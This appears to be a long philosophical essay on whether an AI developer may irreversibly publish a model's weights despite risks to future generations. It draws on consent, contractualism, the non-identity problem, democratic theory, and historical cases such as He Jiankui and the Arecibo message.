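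Hypothetical consent is the agreement that people would give, or could not reasonably refuse, if asked. Surgeons rely on it when they operate on an unconscious stranger. It is the only kind of consent that a developer could claim from later generations, because it does not require anyone to be alive or awake.

### If every unconsented risk is wrong

Critics of the argument attack its opening premise. Someone who builds a bridge, keeps a dog or has a child imposes some risk on people who never agreed to it, including people not yet born. If all of this wrongs them, then almost every act is forbidden. Philosophers call this the paralysis objection. Barbara Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, presses a version of it against theories that do not allow adding up harms and benefits across people. She concludes that many of their principles are aggregation under another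 name, and that the others work only for a few odd cases and would "rule out all action" if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

The premise covers only serious risks, so the obvious reply is to set a threshold for seriousness. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered setting it at a fixed amount of expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. But he could not see how a believer in natural rights would choose the amount. Such a person thinks that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Since she counts even the smallest harm, it would be odd for her to ignore a small chance of a large one.

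The lack of an exact limit on acceptable risk is a real difficulty for the theory, but it doesn't help a developer whose release is clearly too dangerous. A one-in-ten chance of causing a pandemic would exceed any limit that anyone has seriously proposed. The objection does show that lack of consent isn't enough to make imposing a risk wrong. Nozick and Hansson each offered an account of what distinguishes the risks that people may impose without consent from those they may not.

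### Paying for risk

Nozick saw three ways for society to treat an action that might violate somebody's rights: ban it, permit it if the actor compensates those who actually suffer, or permit it if the actor compensates everyone who bears the risk. He thought compensation most suitable where asking for consent in advance is impossible or extremely expensive. A developer could argue that this covers the unborn, who cannot be asked, and that it may therefore release the weights now and pay for any damage later.

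The developer would also have to be able to pay compensation. Moonshot has disclaimed all liability for K3, but a more scrupulous company could put money in a trust or buy insurance. That might work for limited harms, such as a hospital's losses in a cyberattack, if the victims could show which model the criminals had used. It would not work for a pandemic, because the damages would exceed any fund and the insurer might fail too. Nozick observed that some injuries may not be compensable and that an actor may not know in advance whether he can afford the payment.

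He also gave a reason for banning some acts even when the victims would be fully compensated. People would live in fear of assault if anyone could break their arms as long as they paid compensation, and nobody would compensate those who were afraid but never attacked. A model that let any neighbour create a disease would plausibly cause similar fear. He added, however, that people may not be afraid if the probability of harm is low enough.

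An exchange of risks could avoid all these payments. Nozick discusses a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to let each other impose "normal" risks of death, such as by driving past each other's houses. But a person born in 2070 can't impose any risk in return on the staff of a company that released a model in 2026. She could impose risks on people born still later, which makes the arrangement look a little like a chain of exchanges. Nozick considered a similar arrangement within a single lifetime. Some children die in traffic before they are old enough to drive, and he thought it hardly helped them that every adult had once faced the same danger. If he is right, the survivors' ability to impose risks on their own descendants hardly helps the victims of a release.

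Nozick's discussion also bears on what society would owe a developer it stopped. He thought that people who forbid an epileptic to drive in order to protect themselves should compensate him, because driving is a normal and important part of almost everyone's life. They would owe nothing to someone they stopped from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a factory they stopped from using an unusually dangerous process. Publishing a powerful model is more like the factory's process than like driving. A developer could answer that it is simply publishing, which many people do, and Nozick admitted that his principle depends heavily on how one describes the action.

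### Sharing in a system of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to bear risks that others create, and asks what can override it. He rejects the usual rule in risk analysis that a risk is acceptable if total benefits exceed total risks, because it allows some people to endanger others for their own profit. Requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict, since a stranger's car journey puts me at risk without benefiting me. He therefore considers each risk as part of a whole system. Suppose I live near a factory whose products I never buy, while its customers live near one that makes things I use. Each of us bears a risk for the other's benefit, and we may both be better off.

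A system could still expose one class to nearly all the danger and leave it only slightly better off than it would be without any society. Hansson therefore settles on the rule that nobody should bear a risk unless it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage.

Hansson requires that the person at risk should benefit, but not that she repay anyone, so his rule suits people who can give nothing back better than a rule based on exchange would. People in 2070 will inherit vaccines, electric light and a large stock of scientific knowledge from inventors who took risks without consulting them. A developer could say that releases of AI models belong to the same tradition, which on the whole has served later generations very well.

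Almost anything belongs to some tradition that has served people well, so the inventor of leaded petrol could also have appealed to one. Hansson asks for reasons to expose this particular person to this particular risk, so the developer should also show that its own release gives later people a fair share of the benefits. This looks hard to show for a dangerous model. The company and its first users get the revenue and the head start. By 2070 much better models will probably have replaced this one, leaving it with little to offer honest users, but its instructions for the pathogen may still work. The imbalance would disappear if later people had good defences, so the system's fairness depends partly on whether anyone builds them.

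### What nobody could reasonably reject

The best-known modern account of hypothetical agreement is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On his view, an act is wrong if every set of principles that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this differs from asking what everyone would agree to. A saint might agree to bear a terrible burden for others, but she could reasonably reject a principle that required her to.

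Only individuals' own reasons count in Scanlon's test. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. No one facing a headache has a complaint as strong as Ann's, and contractualists don't add the headaches together, so they save Ann.

The test becomes harder to apply when nobody knows who will suffer. A contractualist can then judge an action by each person's prospects beforehand (the ex ante approach) or by how the worst-off person actually fares (the ex post approach). Scanlon originally took the ex post approach. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defended the ex ante approach, and according to Rüger, an earlier version helped change Scanlon's mind.

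Frick's main example concerns a million children who will all die of a virus without a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a separate 99.9 percent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death. If a healthy life scores 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's expected score is 8 with the safe vaccine and 9.99 with the risky one. Any parent who thought only of her own child would choose the risky one. But if all the children receive it, about 1,000 will die, which is a far greater loss for each of them than a paralysed leg. The risky vaccine is therefore the better choice under the ex ante approach, and the safe one under the ex post approach.

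The same calculation is possible for a release, here with illustrative numbers. Suppose eight billion people each have a life worth 80 points, and publishing a model would raise this to 81 for everyone who survives. In one version, separate incidents of misuse kill some people. In the other, there is a small chance that someone uses the model to start an epidemic.

| | Scattered deaths | One possible epidemic |
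|---|---|---|
| What might happen | Each person separately faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of death | A 1 in 1,000 chance that an epidemic kills one person in ten |
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each person's prospects with the release | 80.99 points | 80.99 points |
| Deaths on average | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Chance that anyone dies | Practically certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths if things go badly | About 800,000 | 800 million |

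Each person's expected value is 0.9999 × 81, or about 80.99 points, which is more than the 80 she would have without the release. The ex ante approach therefore permits the release in both versions. It would still permit the release until each person's risk of death reached about 1.2 percent, or roughly 99 million expected deaths.

The ex post approach forbids the release when the deaths are scattered, because some people are practically certain to lose 80 points so that others can gain one. In the case of the possible epidemic, if the victims' complaint counts in full however unlikely the epidemic is, the approach forbids the release but also almost everything else that could conceivably kill someone, and the paralysis objection returns. If one discounts the complaint by the 1 in 1,000 chance that the epidemic happens, it shrinks to 0.08 points, which is less than the single point that everyone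 else would forgo. The ex post approach would then forbid the scattered deaths but permit a 1 in 1,000 risk to 800 million lives, which seems backwards for an irreversible decision.

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the general dilemma between these two approaches. If contractualists judge policies by their actual outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policy creates, and if they judge only by prospects, they may end up doing ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

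An average is also a poor guide to a single gamble. Hansson observes that minimising expected deaths works well for road safety because accidents are so numerous that luck averages out. Luck doesn't average out for a nuclear war, and it wouldn't for the epidemic, which would not recur often enough for deaths to average 800,000.

Rüger raises an objection to Frick that matters particularly for the unborn. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 boxes made of stronger glass, disfiguring the hostages in them and leaving them with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box, so the expected value of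 her life is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Under Frick's approach, you should then let one person die. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

Nobody can know who the people not yet born will be, so an approach that lets anonymity weaken a complaint will weaken all of theirs. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* might offer a partial remedy. It proposes discounting complaints according to the objective risk instead of the risk as the decision-maker sees it. On this view, a developer presumably couldn't weaken later people's complaints just by failing to find out what its model can do.

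*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a further difficulty for the ex ante approach, which can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices deserve compensation. If good prospects fully justified the release, a family that lost three members in the epidemic would have no claim to compensation. Most people would think the family still had one, even if the gamble had been reasonable.

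The calculation also depends on the estimates used. If the model raised each life by only 0.005 points instead of a whole point, the release would make everyone's prospects worse, and the ex ante approach would forbid it. A company that supplies the figures for its own release therefore largely determines whether the approach permits it. Hansson adds that reasonable people follow different rules under uncertainty, so there may be no single gamble they would all accept behind a veil of ignorance. In the debate over John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls thought people behind the veil would guard against the worst position, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average.

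Even a perfect calculation would not settle whether a developer has the standing to make the release. As the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s, a hypothetical contract is not a contract. If I would have sold you my painting for 100 dollars yesterday, you still may not take it today and leave the money. If later people would have accepted the release, that is a very good reason in favour of it, but they still haven't given Moonshot or anyone else the right to decide for them.

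Scanlon's test can still help answer who should decide, because it applies to principles. One can ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that any developer may publish whatever it judges to be safe. People born later could object that this leaves them exposed to the developer with the worst judgment. A developer could object that a principle requiring someone else's agreement first causes delay and may block useful work. For a dangerous model, the objection from people born later looks much stronger than the developer's, but it would be unreasonable for a model that sorts invoices.

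### People who owe their existence to the release

A release often cannot make later people worse off, although the argument so far has assumed that it could. Derek Parfit showed why in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person grew from one particular egg and sperm cell, so if her parents had conceived a child a month later, they would have had a different child. Anything that changes who meets whom, or when they have children, therefore changes who is born. *Justice Between Generations* (Meijers, 2018) describes a society that can either save its resources or use them up. If it uses them up, nobody suffers for 300 years, but the people alive in 400 years have lives that are barely worth living. None of those people would have existed if the society had saved its resources, so using them up is worse for none of them, even though it seems plainly bad.

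Even fairly ordinary events can change who is born, which raises the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites the European Commission's finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would very likely not exist otherwise. An AI model that changed where people studied and worked would have the same effect on a larger scale. After several generations, there might be nobody alive who would have been born without it.

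A hypothetical woman, Mira, is born in 2085 to parents who met through jobs that the release created. At 30 she dies in an epidemic that a criminal created with the released weights. She has an obvious complaint against the criminal, because she would have lived longer without his crime. Her complaint against the developer is much less clear, because without the release she would never have been born. If her 30 years were good, it is hard to say that the release made her worse off.

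The problem doesn't apply to anyone already alive at the time of the release, and it applies to few of the children born in the following months, so a catastrophe within a few years would harm its victims in the ordinary way. It weakens developers' arguments as well as their critics'. The calculation above compared 80 points without the release with 80.99 points with it, as if the same people would exist in both cases. Mira wouldn't exist without the release, so she has no score of 80 to compare with. A developer that can't have harmed her can't easily claim to have improved her prospects either, unless coming into existence is itself a benefit, which philosophers dispute.

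One reply is to give up the idea that a wrong needs a victim. On an impersonal view, a 2115 in which people live in fear of epidemics is worse than one in which people live in safety, whoever those people are. This explains why using up the resources is bad. But Mira no longer has any special complaint, and because the view compares whole states of the world, a developer may answer that the model's benefits outweigh the deaths.

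Others still hold that the release can harm particular people, but they define harm differently. Meijers reports the proposal that people are harmed if they fall below some threshold, such as a minimum level of welfare, whether or not they could have been better off. This definition suits a release that left later people destitute or constantly ill, but it is less useful for judging one that left them prosperous though somewhat less safe than other people would have been in their place.

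A further reply appeals to rights. Palombella (2023), in *Irreversible Choices and Future Generations' Rights*, distinguishes a person's overall well-being from whether someone has violated her rights. He argues that a person who sets a bomb with a thirty-year timer is no less responsible because the children it will kill are not yet born. In his view, people may dispose of their own present but not of other people's future, at least where its most essential conditions are at stake.

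This reply depends on what a right is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the will theory hold that a right-holder must be able to enforce or waive her right. Consent is a kind of waiver, so on this theory the unborn have no rights against the living, for the same reason that they can't consent. Palombella follows the rival interest theory, on which a right protects a person's important interests whether or not she can exercise it. That seems more plausible, since newborn babies surely have rights but can't waive them. Even so, Mira would be claiming a right that the developer could have respected only by preventing her existence. Meijers cites Kumar's answer that wronging someone doesn't always require harming her.

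Contractualists face a version of this problem. *Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem* (2016) argues that we owe a justification to people who will exist, but not to people who merely might have existed. Other contractualists consider types of people, such as "a person living in 2115", rather than particular individuals. In *Navigating Nonidentity*, Martin (2024) argues that this could mean either that the type itself has reasons or that individuals have reasons because they belong to the type, and that neither interpretation fits Scanlon's theory. The worry is understandable, because the theory concerns what we owe to each other and a type is not a person.

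People born after an irreversible AI release may owe their existence to it, which makes it hard for them to claim that it left them worse off. This is less of a problem for the complaint that the developer had no right to decide for them. In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who plan to have no children until a rich man pays them to produce a child who will be his slave. The child would not exist without the contract, and her life may be worth living, but it would be absurd to conclude that the contract binds her. Nobody gets authority over a person merely by causing her to exist, and she can deny that authority without claiming that she would otherwise have been better off. Someone who owes her existence to an AI release can likewise be glad that it happened and still say that the developer had no right to make that decision.

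Mira's complaint is weaker than the slave's because a published file doesn't give orders as a master does. She still has to show that the release was an exercise of power over people in her position. Foreclosure is also hard for her to claim, because it covers only options that later people "would otherwise have had", and Mira personally would otherwise have had none. The definition works only if "later people" means whoever is alive at the time, as in the statement that a country's voters lost the right to a referendum in 1950. This usage is natural, but it makes the complaint one that Mira shares with everyone in her generation, not a personal injury.

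### He Jiankui's edited embryos

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had altered the genes of twin girls while they were embryos. He said he wanted to protect them from HIV. Their parents had agreed, but the girls couldn't, and neither could any descendants who might inherit the changes. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that a third edited child was born later and that many scientists worried about side effects that could pass to later generations.

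Lack of consent can't be what was distinctively wrong with He Jiankui's experiment, because no child consents to her genes. Every couple who conceive a child risk passing on a disease, but they do so within a practice to which we all owe our lives, whereas the experiment offered the girls very little. The fathers were HIV-positive, and clinics could already prevent infection at conception by washing the sperm. The girls got uncertain protection against a virus they could avoid in other ways, and were exposed to unknown genetic side effects. It is doubtful that the experiment improved even their prospects, so it was probably wrong on Frick's approach as well as on the ex post one.

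The non-identity problem applies to only some of the possible complaints about He's project. MIT Technology Review reports that his team edited the twins when they were newly fertilised embryos. By then the girls' identities were settled, at least on Parfit's view, and the team could have implanted the same embryos unedited. If the editing injures them, they will be worse off than they would have been without it. But China barred HIV-positive patients from assisted reproduction, and KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China* reports that the authorities found He had forged ethical review documents and blood tests to get round the ban. Without the forgeries the girls would probably not exist, so they could complain that the editing harmed them, but hardly that the project as a whole did. Their great-grandchildren may be unable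 to complain of harm at all, since different edits, or none, might have led to different marriages and children.

The objection that He Jiankui had no business making the decision applies equally to all three children, and it would hold even if they all turned out perfectly healthy. His punishment did not require proof that the edits had hurt anyone. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about 430,000 dollars, and he received a lifetime ban from reproductive medicine. The court said that He and two colleagues lacked the proper certification and had deliberately broken national regulations in pursuit of "fame and wealth", according to The Scientist's *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail*.

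The comparison between AI developers and He Jiankui is imperfect, since some differences make an AI release look worse and others make it look better. The genetic changes He made can spread only if the three people who carry them have children. They could choose not to, or could screen their embryos, although it would be unfair to ask this of them. Published weights can reach millions of strangers within days. But He lied to the people who were supposed to check his work and broke existing rules. Moonshot announced its release in advance, and no rule reserved the decision for anyone else.

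## Democratic authority over later generations

A legislature could require a vote of its members, or of the whole public, before anyone releases the weights of a dangerous model. No such rule existed when Moonshot published K3. The rule would take the decision away from a few employees with a product to sell. But it isn't obvious that a vote would make the release legitimate to people born in 2070, who would have no say in that decision either.

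### Who has a claim to vote

The political philosopher Robert Goodin defends the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Arguments about democracy usually start from an existing group, such as the citizens of France, and concern how that group should decide things. Goodin thinks this skips the question of who should be in the group. If any group counts as a people, whoever it leaves out, then elections in which only men could vote were not undemocratic. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, takes this as a refutation of the usual starting point.

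Goodin's version, which he first set out in a 2007 article, is deliberately broad. It covers everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. A narrower version is circular, because who is affected depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes. Suppose a village votes on whether to dam a river. If only those affected by the actual result may vote, the farmers downstream have a claim only if the village decides to build, and by then the vote is over. Under the broad version, they may vote whatever the outcome, because the village could decide to build. Goodin accepts that this would ideally lead to everyone in the world being able to vote on everything. The political theorists Fung and Gray also use the principle to question whether democratic authority has to govern a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory.

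The principle gives Chinese voters no special claim to decide on a Chinese company's release, since people everywhere can download the weights. It also seems to include people not yet born. Goodin calls them "ontologically disenfranchised", meaning they cannot vote because they don't exist, but he thinks their interests still count.

The main rival, the all-subjected principle, holds that only people whom a decision commands or coerces have a claim to a say in it. That would explain why a Norwegian has no vote in Danish elections, even if Danish fishing policy affects her income. Applied to a release, however, the principle seems to exclude nearly everyone, including most people alive today, because publishing a file commands nobody. At most it covers the large companies that have to follow Moonshot's licence. A law against publishing would command developers, so they and their fellow citizens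 would have a claim to vote on it. Defenders of open weights might welcome this result, but it doesn't settle whether a developer may publish, because the principle covers only commands and a release can exercise power without them.

Ludvig Beckman uses the idea of legal subjection to argue that later generations need no vote today. As Rose (2016) reconstructs the argument in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, later people will be sovereign in their turn, so an old law will apply to them only if they choose to keep it. Rose replies that generations overlap. Someone born the day after a vote lives under the new law for decades before people of her age or younger outnumber those who were alive when it passed. Until then, she depends on the older group to change it.

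Neither side's reasoning fits a release very well. Beckman can set aside later people's claims because they will be able to repeal what they dislike, but they can't repeal a release. Rose's younger generation eventually becomes the majority, but by then it can't undo the release by voting. More generally, Beckman disputes in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* (2023) that democratic legitimacy always requires including future generations in decisions. Emmelhainz argues in a conference draft, *Intergenerational Legitimacy*, that any democratic theory of legitimacy should take account of them, and that a theory that can't do so contradicts itself.

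Torbjörn Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* (2007) that the all-affected principle doesn't include distant generations. He relies on the non-identity problem to argue that a political decision doesn't affect people who owe their existence to it. He applies this even to careless disposal of nuclear waste, which he thinks may be wrong, but not because it goes against the interests of anyone who will live with the waste. If he is right, a vote of the living would include nearly everyone a release affects. But he is using "affect" in a narrow sense. In the ordinary sense, a release would seem to affect a patient who dies in 2300 of a disease that someone built with the model, even if she owes her existence to the release.

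### The size of the electorate

If later people do count, they greatly outnumber the living. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French institute for demographic studies, uses United Nations projections to put the world's population at 8.3 billion, with 16 births a year for every 1,000 people. That makes about 133 million births a year, or 133 billion over a thousand years if the number stays constant. The share of the living among everyone affected would be:

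8.3 ÷ (8.3 + 133) ≈ 0.059

A unanimous vote of everyone alive would represent about 6 percent of the people concerned, and a bare majority about 3 percent. Europe's 743 million people would make up half a percent.

The result doesn't depend on a very large future population. If life expectancy stays at today's 74 years, 133 million births a year would eventually keep the population steady at a little under 10 billion. If births fell to half that number, the share made up of people alive today would rise only to 11 percent. The choice of a thousand years also matters little, since at the present rate people born from now on will outnumber today's population after about 62 years.

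It does matter whether everyone's vote counts equally. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby examine whether people should have more voting weight on decisions that affect them more. K3 will probably affect people in 2900 very little, so they would get hardly any weight under such a scheme. The table gives each living person one vote and assumes that the weight of later people halves over a fixed period. The periods are only illustrative.

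| How fast the effect on newcomers fades | Share of the total vote held by the living |
|---|---|
| Halves every 10 years | About 81% |
| Halves every 50 years | About 46% |
| Halves every 200 years | About 18% |
| Doesn't fade for a thousand years | About 6% |

The 6 percent figure is therefore right only for a release whose effects do not weaken over time. People alive now have most of the stake in a model that will be obsolete in a decade, but only a small part of the stake in instructions that would still let an amateur make a pathogen two centuries from now.

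A small share can also be enough if it is chosen at random. Pollsters estimate the opinions of a whole country from a thousand interviews, and 8.3 billion people picked at random from the next thousand years would represent everyone in that period very well. But the people alive today aren't a random sample. They all live at the start of the period, so they receive the early benefits of a release and miss most of the later harm.

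Tännsjö suggests that when an electorate leaves out some of those affected, "it might be better to include none", because including only the others may bias the result in their favour. That advice is hard to follow here because, if the public were excluded, the company could still publish the file, and its staff are living people with more to gain from publication than most.

### Jefferson and Madison

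Thomas Jefferson and James Madison argued about the rights of later generations soon after the United States adopted its constitution. Jefferson was then the American minister in Paris, where the French were starting to write a constitution of their own. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter dated 6 September 1789, he asked "Whether one generation of men has a right to bind another". He answered no, because the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take what it produces for a time, but do not own it outright.

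Jefferson first imagined a society in which everyone turns 21 on the same day and dies together 34 years later. That generation could borrow for 34 years at age 21 but for only one year at 54, since any longer debt would fall on people who never agreed to it. Real generations overlap, so he calculated how long it would take for a majority of the adults who had made a decision to die. Using the mortality tables of the French naturalist Buffon, he arrived at 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years.

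Jefferson first applied this limit to public debt. He imagined that the subjects of Louis XV had borrowed from Genoa, spent the money on food and drink, and promised that the next generation would pay interest forever. He thought the French of 1789 would owe Genoa nothing. By the same reasoning, he argued, every law and constitution would expire after 19 years, and enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force, and not of right".

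Jefferson preferred laws that lapse unless someone renews them, even though later generations could repeal laws they disliked. He didn't think the power of repeal left them equally free, because the people can't all assemble, their representatives may be corrupt, and factions can block a repeal that most citizens want. He held to this idea for the rest of his life. The Wilson Quarterly's *Thomas Jefferson and Dangers Past* quotes him restating it in 1816 and again in 1824, when he was 81.

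James Madison replied on 4 February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, calling the idea a great one but raising several difficulties. He warned that a constitution that expired every 19 years might leave the country without a government. If property laws lapsed too, property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would fight over whether to renew the old rules.

His objection about inheritance matters more here. He wrote that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state, and that the dead have improved it. Whoever enjoys those improvements also takes on an obligation. Some debts also benefit the unborn, such as those taken on to repel an invader whose conquest would have lasted for generations. He thought fairness requires that the burdens passed on not exceed the benefits.

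Madison also thought Jefferson's argument had unacceptable consequences. If a law binds only those who agreed to it, a majority can't bind a minority, and every young person who came of age would need to approve every existing law. He saw no way to avoid these consequences except tacit assent, which can be inferred when nobody expressly objects.

Releasing K3 would fail Jefferson's test badly, at least on a literal reading, because he thought an unreliable power of repeal was not enough, and a release leaves no power of repeal at all. But he was writing about debts and laws, and K3 is neither. His idea of usufruct is more useful here than his 19-year limit. A person with the usufruct of an orchard may eat the apples but may not cut down the trees. Cutting them down would exceed her rights even though it gives no orders to the next occupant. Publishing a model that helps amateurs make pathogens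 seems to damage what later generations inherit in the same way, while publishing one that reads medical scans adds to it.

Madison's balance of benefits and burdens would lead to a similar conclusion about both models, and it explains better why the living may do some permanent things. But it provides no remedy for an unfair release, because a parliament can refuse to pay an unfair debt but can't recall a released file. Tacit assent helps even less, because people born after a release are like Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

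### A constitution locked for 300 years

A thought experiment helps show how much a vote contributes. The founders of a new state adopt a constitution with a clause that forbids any change for 300 years. After that, parliament may amend it by a three-quarters majority. About ten generations will live under rules they cannot legally change.

Suppose the founders held a referendum and every adult voted yes. The vote would settle any complaint from their own generation, but it would do little to answer one from someone born 150 years later. She could say that a unanimous vote among other people doesn't bind her, just as a unanimous vote in Norway doesn't bind a Dane. The number of votes seems to give the founders no extra right over her. If so, a referendum on an AI release would have the same limit.

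Her complaint is weaker if the locked rules protect free elections than if they establish a state church. Rose argues that a stable constitution can be necessary for both the living and later generations to govern themselves, because they need working institutions to decide anything.

A release also looks worse than a constitution because it is harder to undo. Judges can reinterpret a constitution, officials can stop enforcing it, and, as a last resort, people can overthrow it in a revolution. A revolution may kill many people, so it would be callous to tell the tenth generation that it is free because it can always revolt. But even a revolution could not recall a file from private computers all over the world.

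In another respect the constitution is worse than a release, because it governs people every day and on many subjects. A release leaves later parliaments all their legal powers. They can ban the use of K3, punish those who misuse it and pay for defences against it. The only law they can't make effective is one that depends on the weights being secret.

Goodin holds that a sovereign people may not bind a later one, and that each generation should be free, both formally and in practice, to make its own laws. Any AI release would leave later generations formally free, but they may lose that freedom in practice if the release crosses Karnein's threshold and coping with it takes up a large share of a society's capacity.

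But it is impossible to leave every generation completely free. Rose observes that if the living refuse to bind the next generation at all, that generation will be free to bind the one after it. Publishing a model is an especially clear case because it can happen only once. If the people of 2026 keep the weights private so that their children can choose, and the children publish, the children have chosen for everyone who follows. No electorate will ever include everyone concerned, so requiring one that does would mean that nobody may ever release anything permanent, including the printing press.

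Fritsch offers a more workable standard in *Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations*. Democracy involves taking turns at ruling and being ruled, so people who believe in it should leave later generations a fair turn. An irreversible release prevents later generations from making their own decision about releasing that model. Whether they still have a fair turn overall depends on how much the model restricts their other decisions.

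### The living as trustees

A democrat can make a fairly good case for letting a government decide whether to publish a model. The government answers to living citizens, who can vote it out. Opponents can contest the plan in parliament, in court and in the press before anything irreversible happens. Although later generations can't take part, living people can act as their trustees, holding the power to decide for their benefit.

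The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Representing Future Generations* (2010) that the living should act as trustees of the democratic process alone, because a trustee needs to know what the beneficiary wants, and nobody knows much about what people will want in 2300. Whatever later citizens want, they will need some way of deciding it together.

Thompson gives two versions of present citizens' duty to their successors. The less demanding one adapts John Locke's rule that a person may take common land if she leaves "enough, and as good" for others. It requires present citizens to leave their successors at least as much capacity for collective decisions as they have themselves. The more demanding version requires them to increase that capacity as far as they can without reducing their own control. Thompson doesn't choose between them, though he warns that the second may require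 too much of earlier generations.

A model for reading medical scans seems to pass both tests easily. A model that allowed any small group to bring down a power grid might fail both, because governments that face constant sabotage tend to rule by emergency decree. Based on evidence from July 2026, K3 probably passes. Because the test concerns only the capacity to govern, it could permit a release that made later generations much poorer or sicker but left their parliaments working. Thompson could reply that other moral principles cover such harms.

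A company could pass this test too, which is the harder problem for the question of standing. If a release leaves later citizens with as much control as before, it does so whoever publishes it. The test helps identify acceptable releases, but it doesn't by itself explain why a parliament should decide on them. Ordinary trust law may provide the missing part of the explanation. Trustees must keep accounts, can't normally profit from the property and must answer to a court. Moonshot had commercial reasons to publish and no such court to answer to. Voters are also poor trustees by these standards, because they stand to profit from a release themselves.

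### Voters who favour themselves

Thompson accepts that democracies neglect the future. He names four causes: people prefer what is near to what is distant, representatives are supposed to respond to current citizens, politicians want results before their terms end, and many democracies favour the old over the young. The first three apply directly to an AI release. Voters can use a helpful free model before the next election, but if it causes an epidemic in 2060, the minister who approved it will have retired long before.

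Parents' love for their children reduces this bias, but only for a while. Goodin imagines that everyone has two children and that a generation lasts 30 years. After 300 years, each person has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, descendants in the tenth generation (he mistakenly gives 256), and each of those descendants has as many ancestors in the present generation. He thinks nobody can feel a parent's concern for so many strangers, and that later generations therefore need public duties to protect them.

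Jefferson's letter contains a premise that is even more awkward for democrats. He wrote that the rights of a whole society "can be no more than the sum of the rights of the individuals". If no single person has a right to decide for people born in 2100, then eight billion people together have no such right either. On that premise, neither a majority nor Moonshot has any standing over later generations.

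Not everyone accepts Jefferson's premise, because citizens together can tax and imprison people, which none of them may do alone. But they claim those powers over members of their own society, who can vote and who benefit from common institutions. The unborn can't yet do either. So Jefferson's conclusion may hold for later generations even if his premise is too simple to apply to living people.

Goodin reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He thinks the interests of future people limit what a majority may legitimately do, much as the right not to be tortured does. In his view, a parliament that voted to publish a pathogen-making model would be acting undemocratically, even if it had followed every procedure.

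A majority still has some advantages over a firm. It can have legitimate authority over its own living citizens, who had a vote and could campaign against the plan. This matters a great deal for models that become obsolete quickly, because the living have most of the stake in them, but a vote in one country gives no authority over people in others. Public debate also brings out objections while there is still time to act on them. And a state usually outlives a company. If it publishes a risky model, it can build vaccine factories and fund them for fifty years, which would help to meet Madison's condition that the burdens left to later generations not exceed the benefits. A later parliament might cut the funding, but people could still ask the state to restore it.

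The evidence on how democracies treat later generations is mixed. According to a summary in Philosophy News, democracies do better than autocracies at preserving forests, keeping public finances sustainable and educating young children, but still have a built-in bias toward the short term. This compares democracies only with other kinds of state, so it doesn't show that a parliament would be more careful than a company. Later governments can also keep correcting problems with forests and schools. Scholars such as Lawrence and Reder (2025) want proxies to represent future generations in today's decisions, which might reduce the bias, but future generations still wouldn't be making the decisions themselves.

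### Messages to other stars

Astronomers have already made a decision of this kind. On 16 November 1974, Frank Drake and his colleagues used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message of 1,679 binary digits toward M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. The message included a simple drawing of a human being and the number of people on Earth. After it had been sent and could not be recalled, the British astronomer Martin Ryle protested that revealing our position to beings who might be hostile was dangerous.

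A reply to Drake's 1974 message can't arrive for about 50,000 years, so it couldn't harm anyone alive when the message was sent. At the present rate, more than six trillion people will be born before a reply could arrive. The all-affected principle, at least in its causal sense, would therefore exclude everyone who was alive to vote on the message. The all-subjected principle would give nobody a vote, because the message contains no orders for anyone on Earth.

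In 2017, by contrast, another group sent a message toward Luyten's Star, which is about 12 light years away, so an answer could come within 25 years of the transmission. A worldwide vote on sending it would have included most of the people who might have to deal with an answer. A United Nations General Assembly vote on the message to M13 could not have secured the agreement of anyone who will face the consequences.

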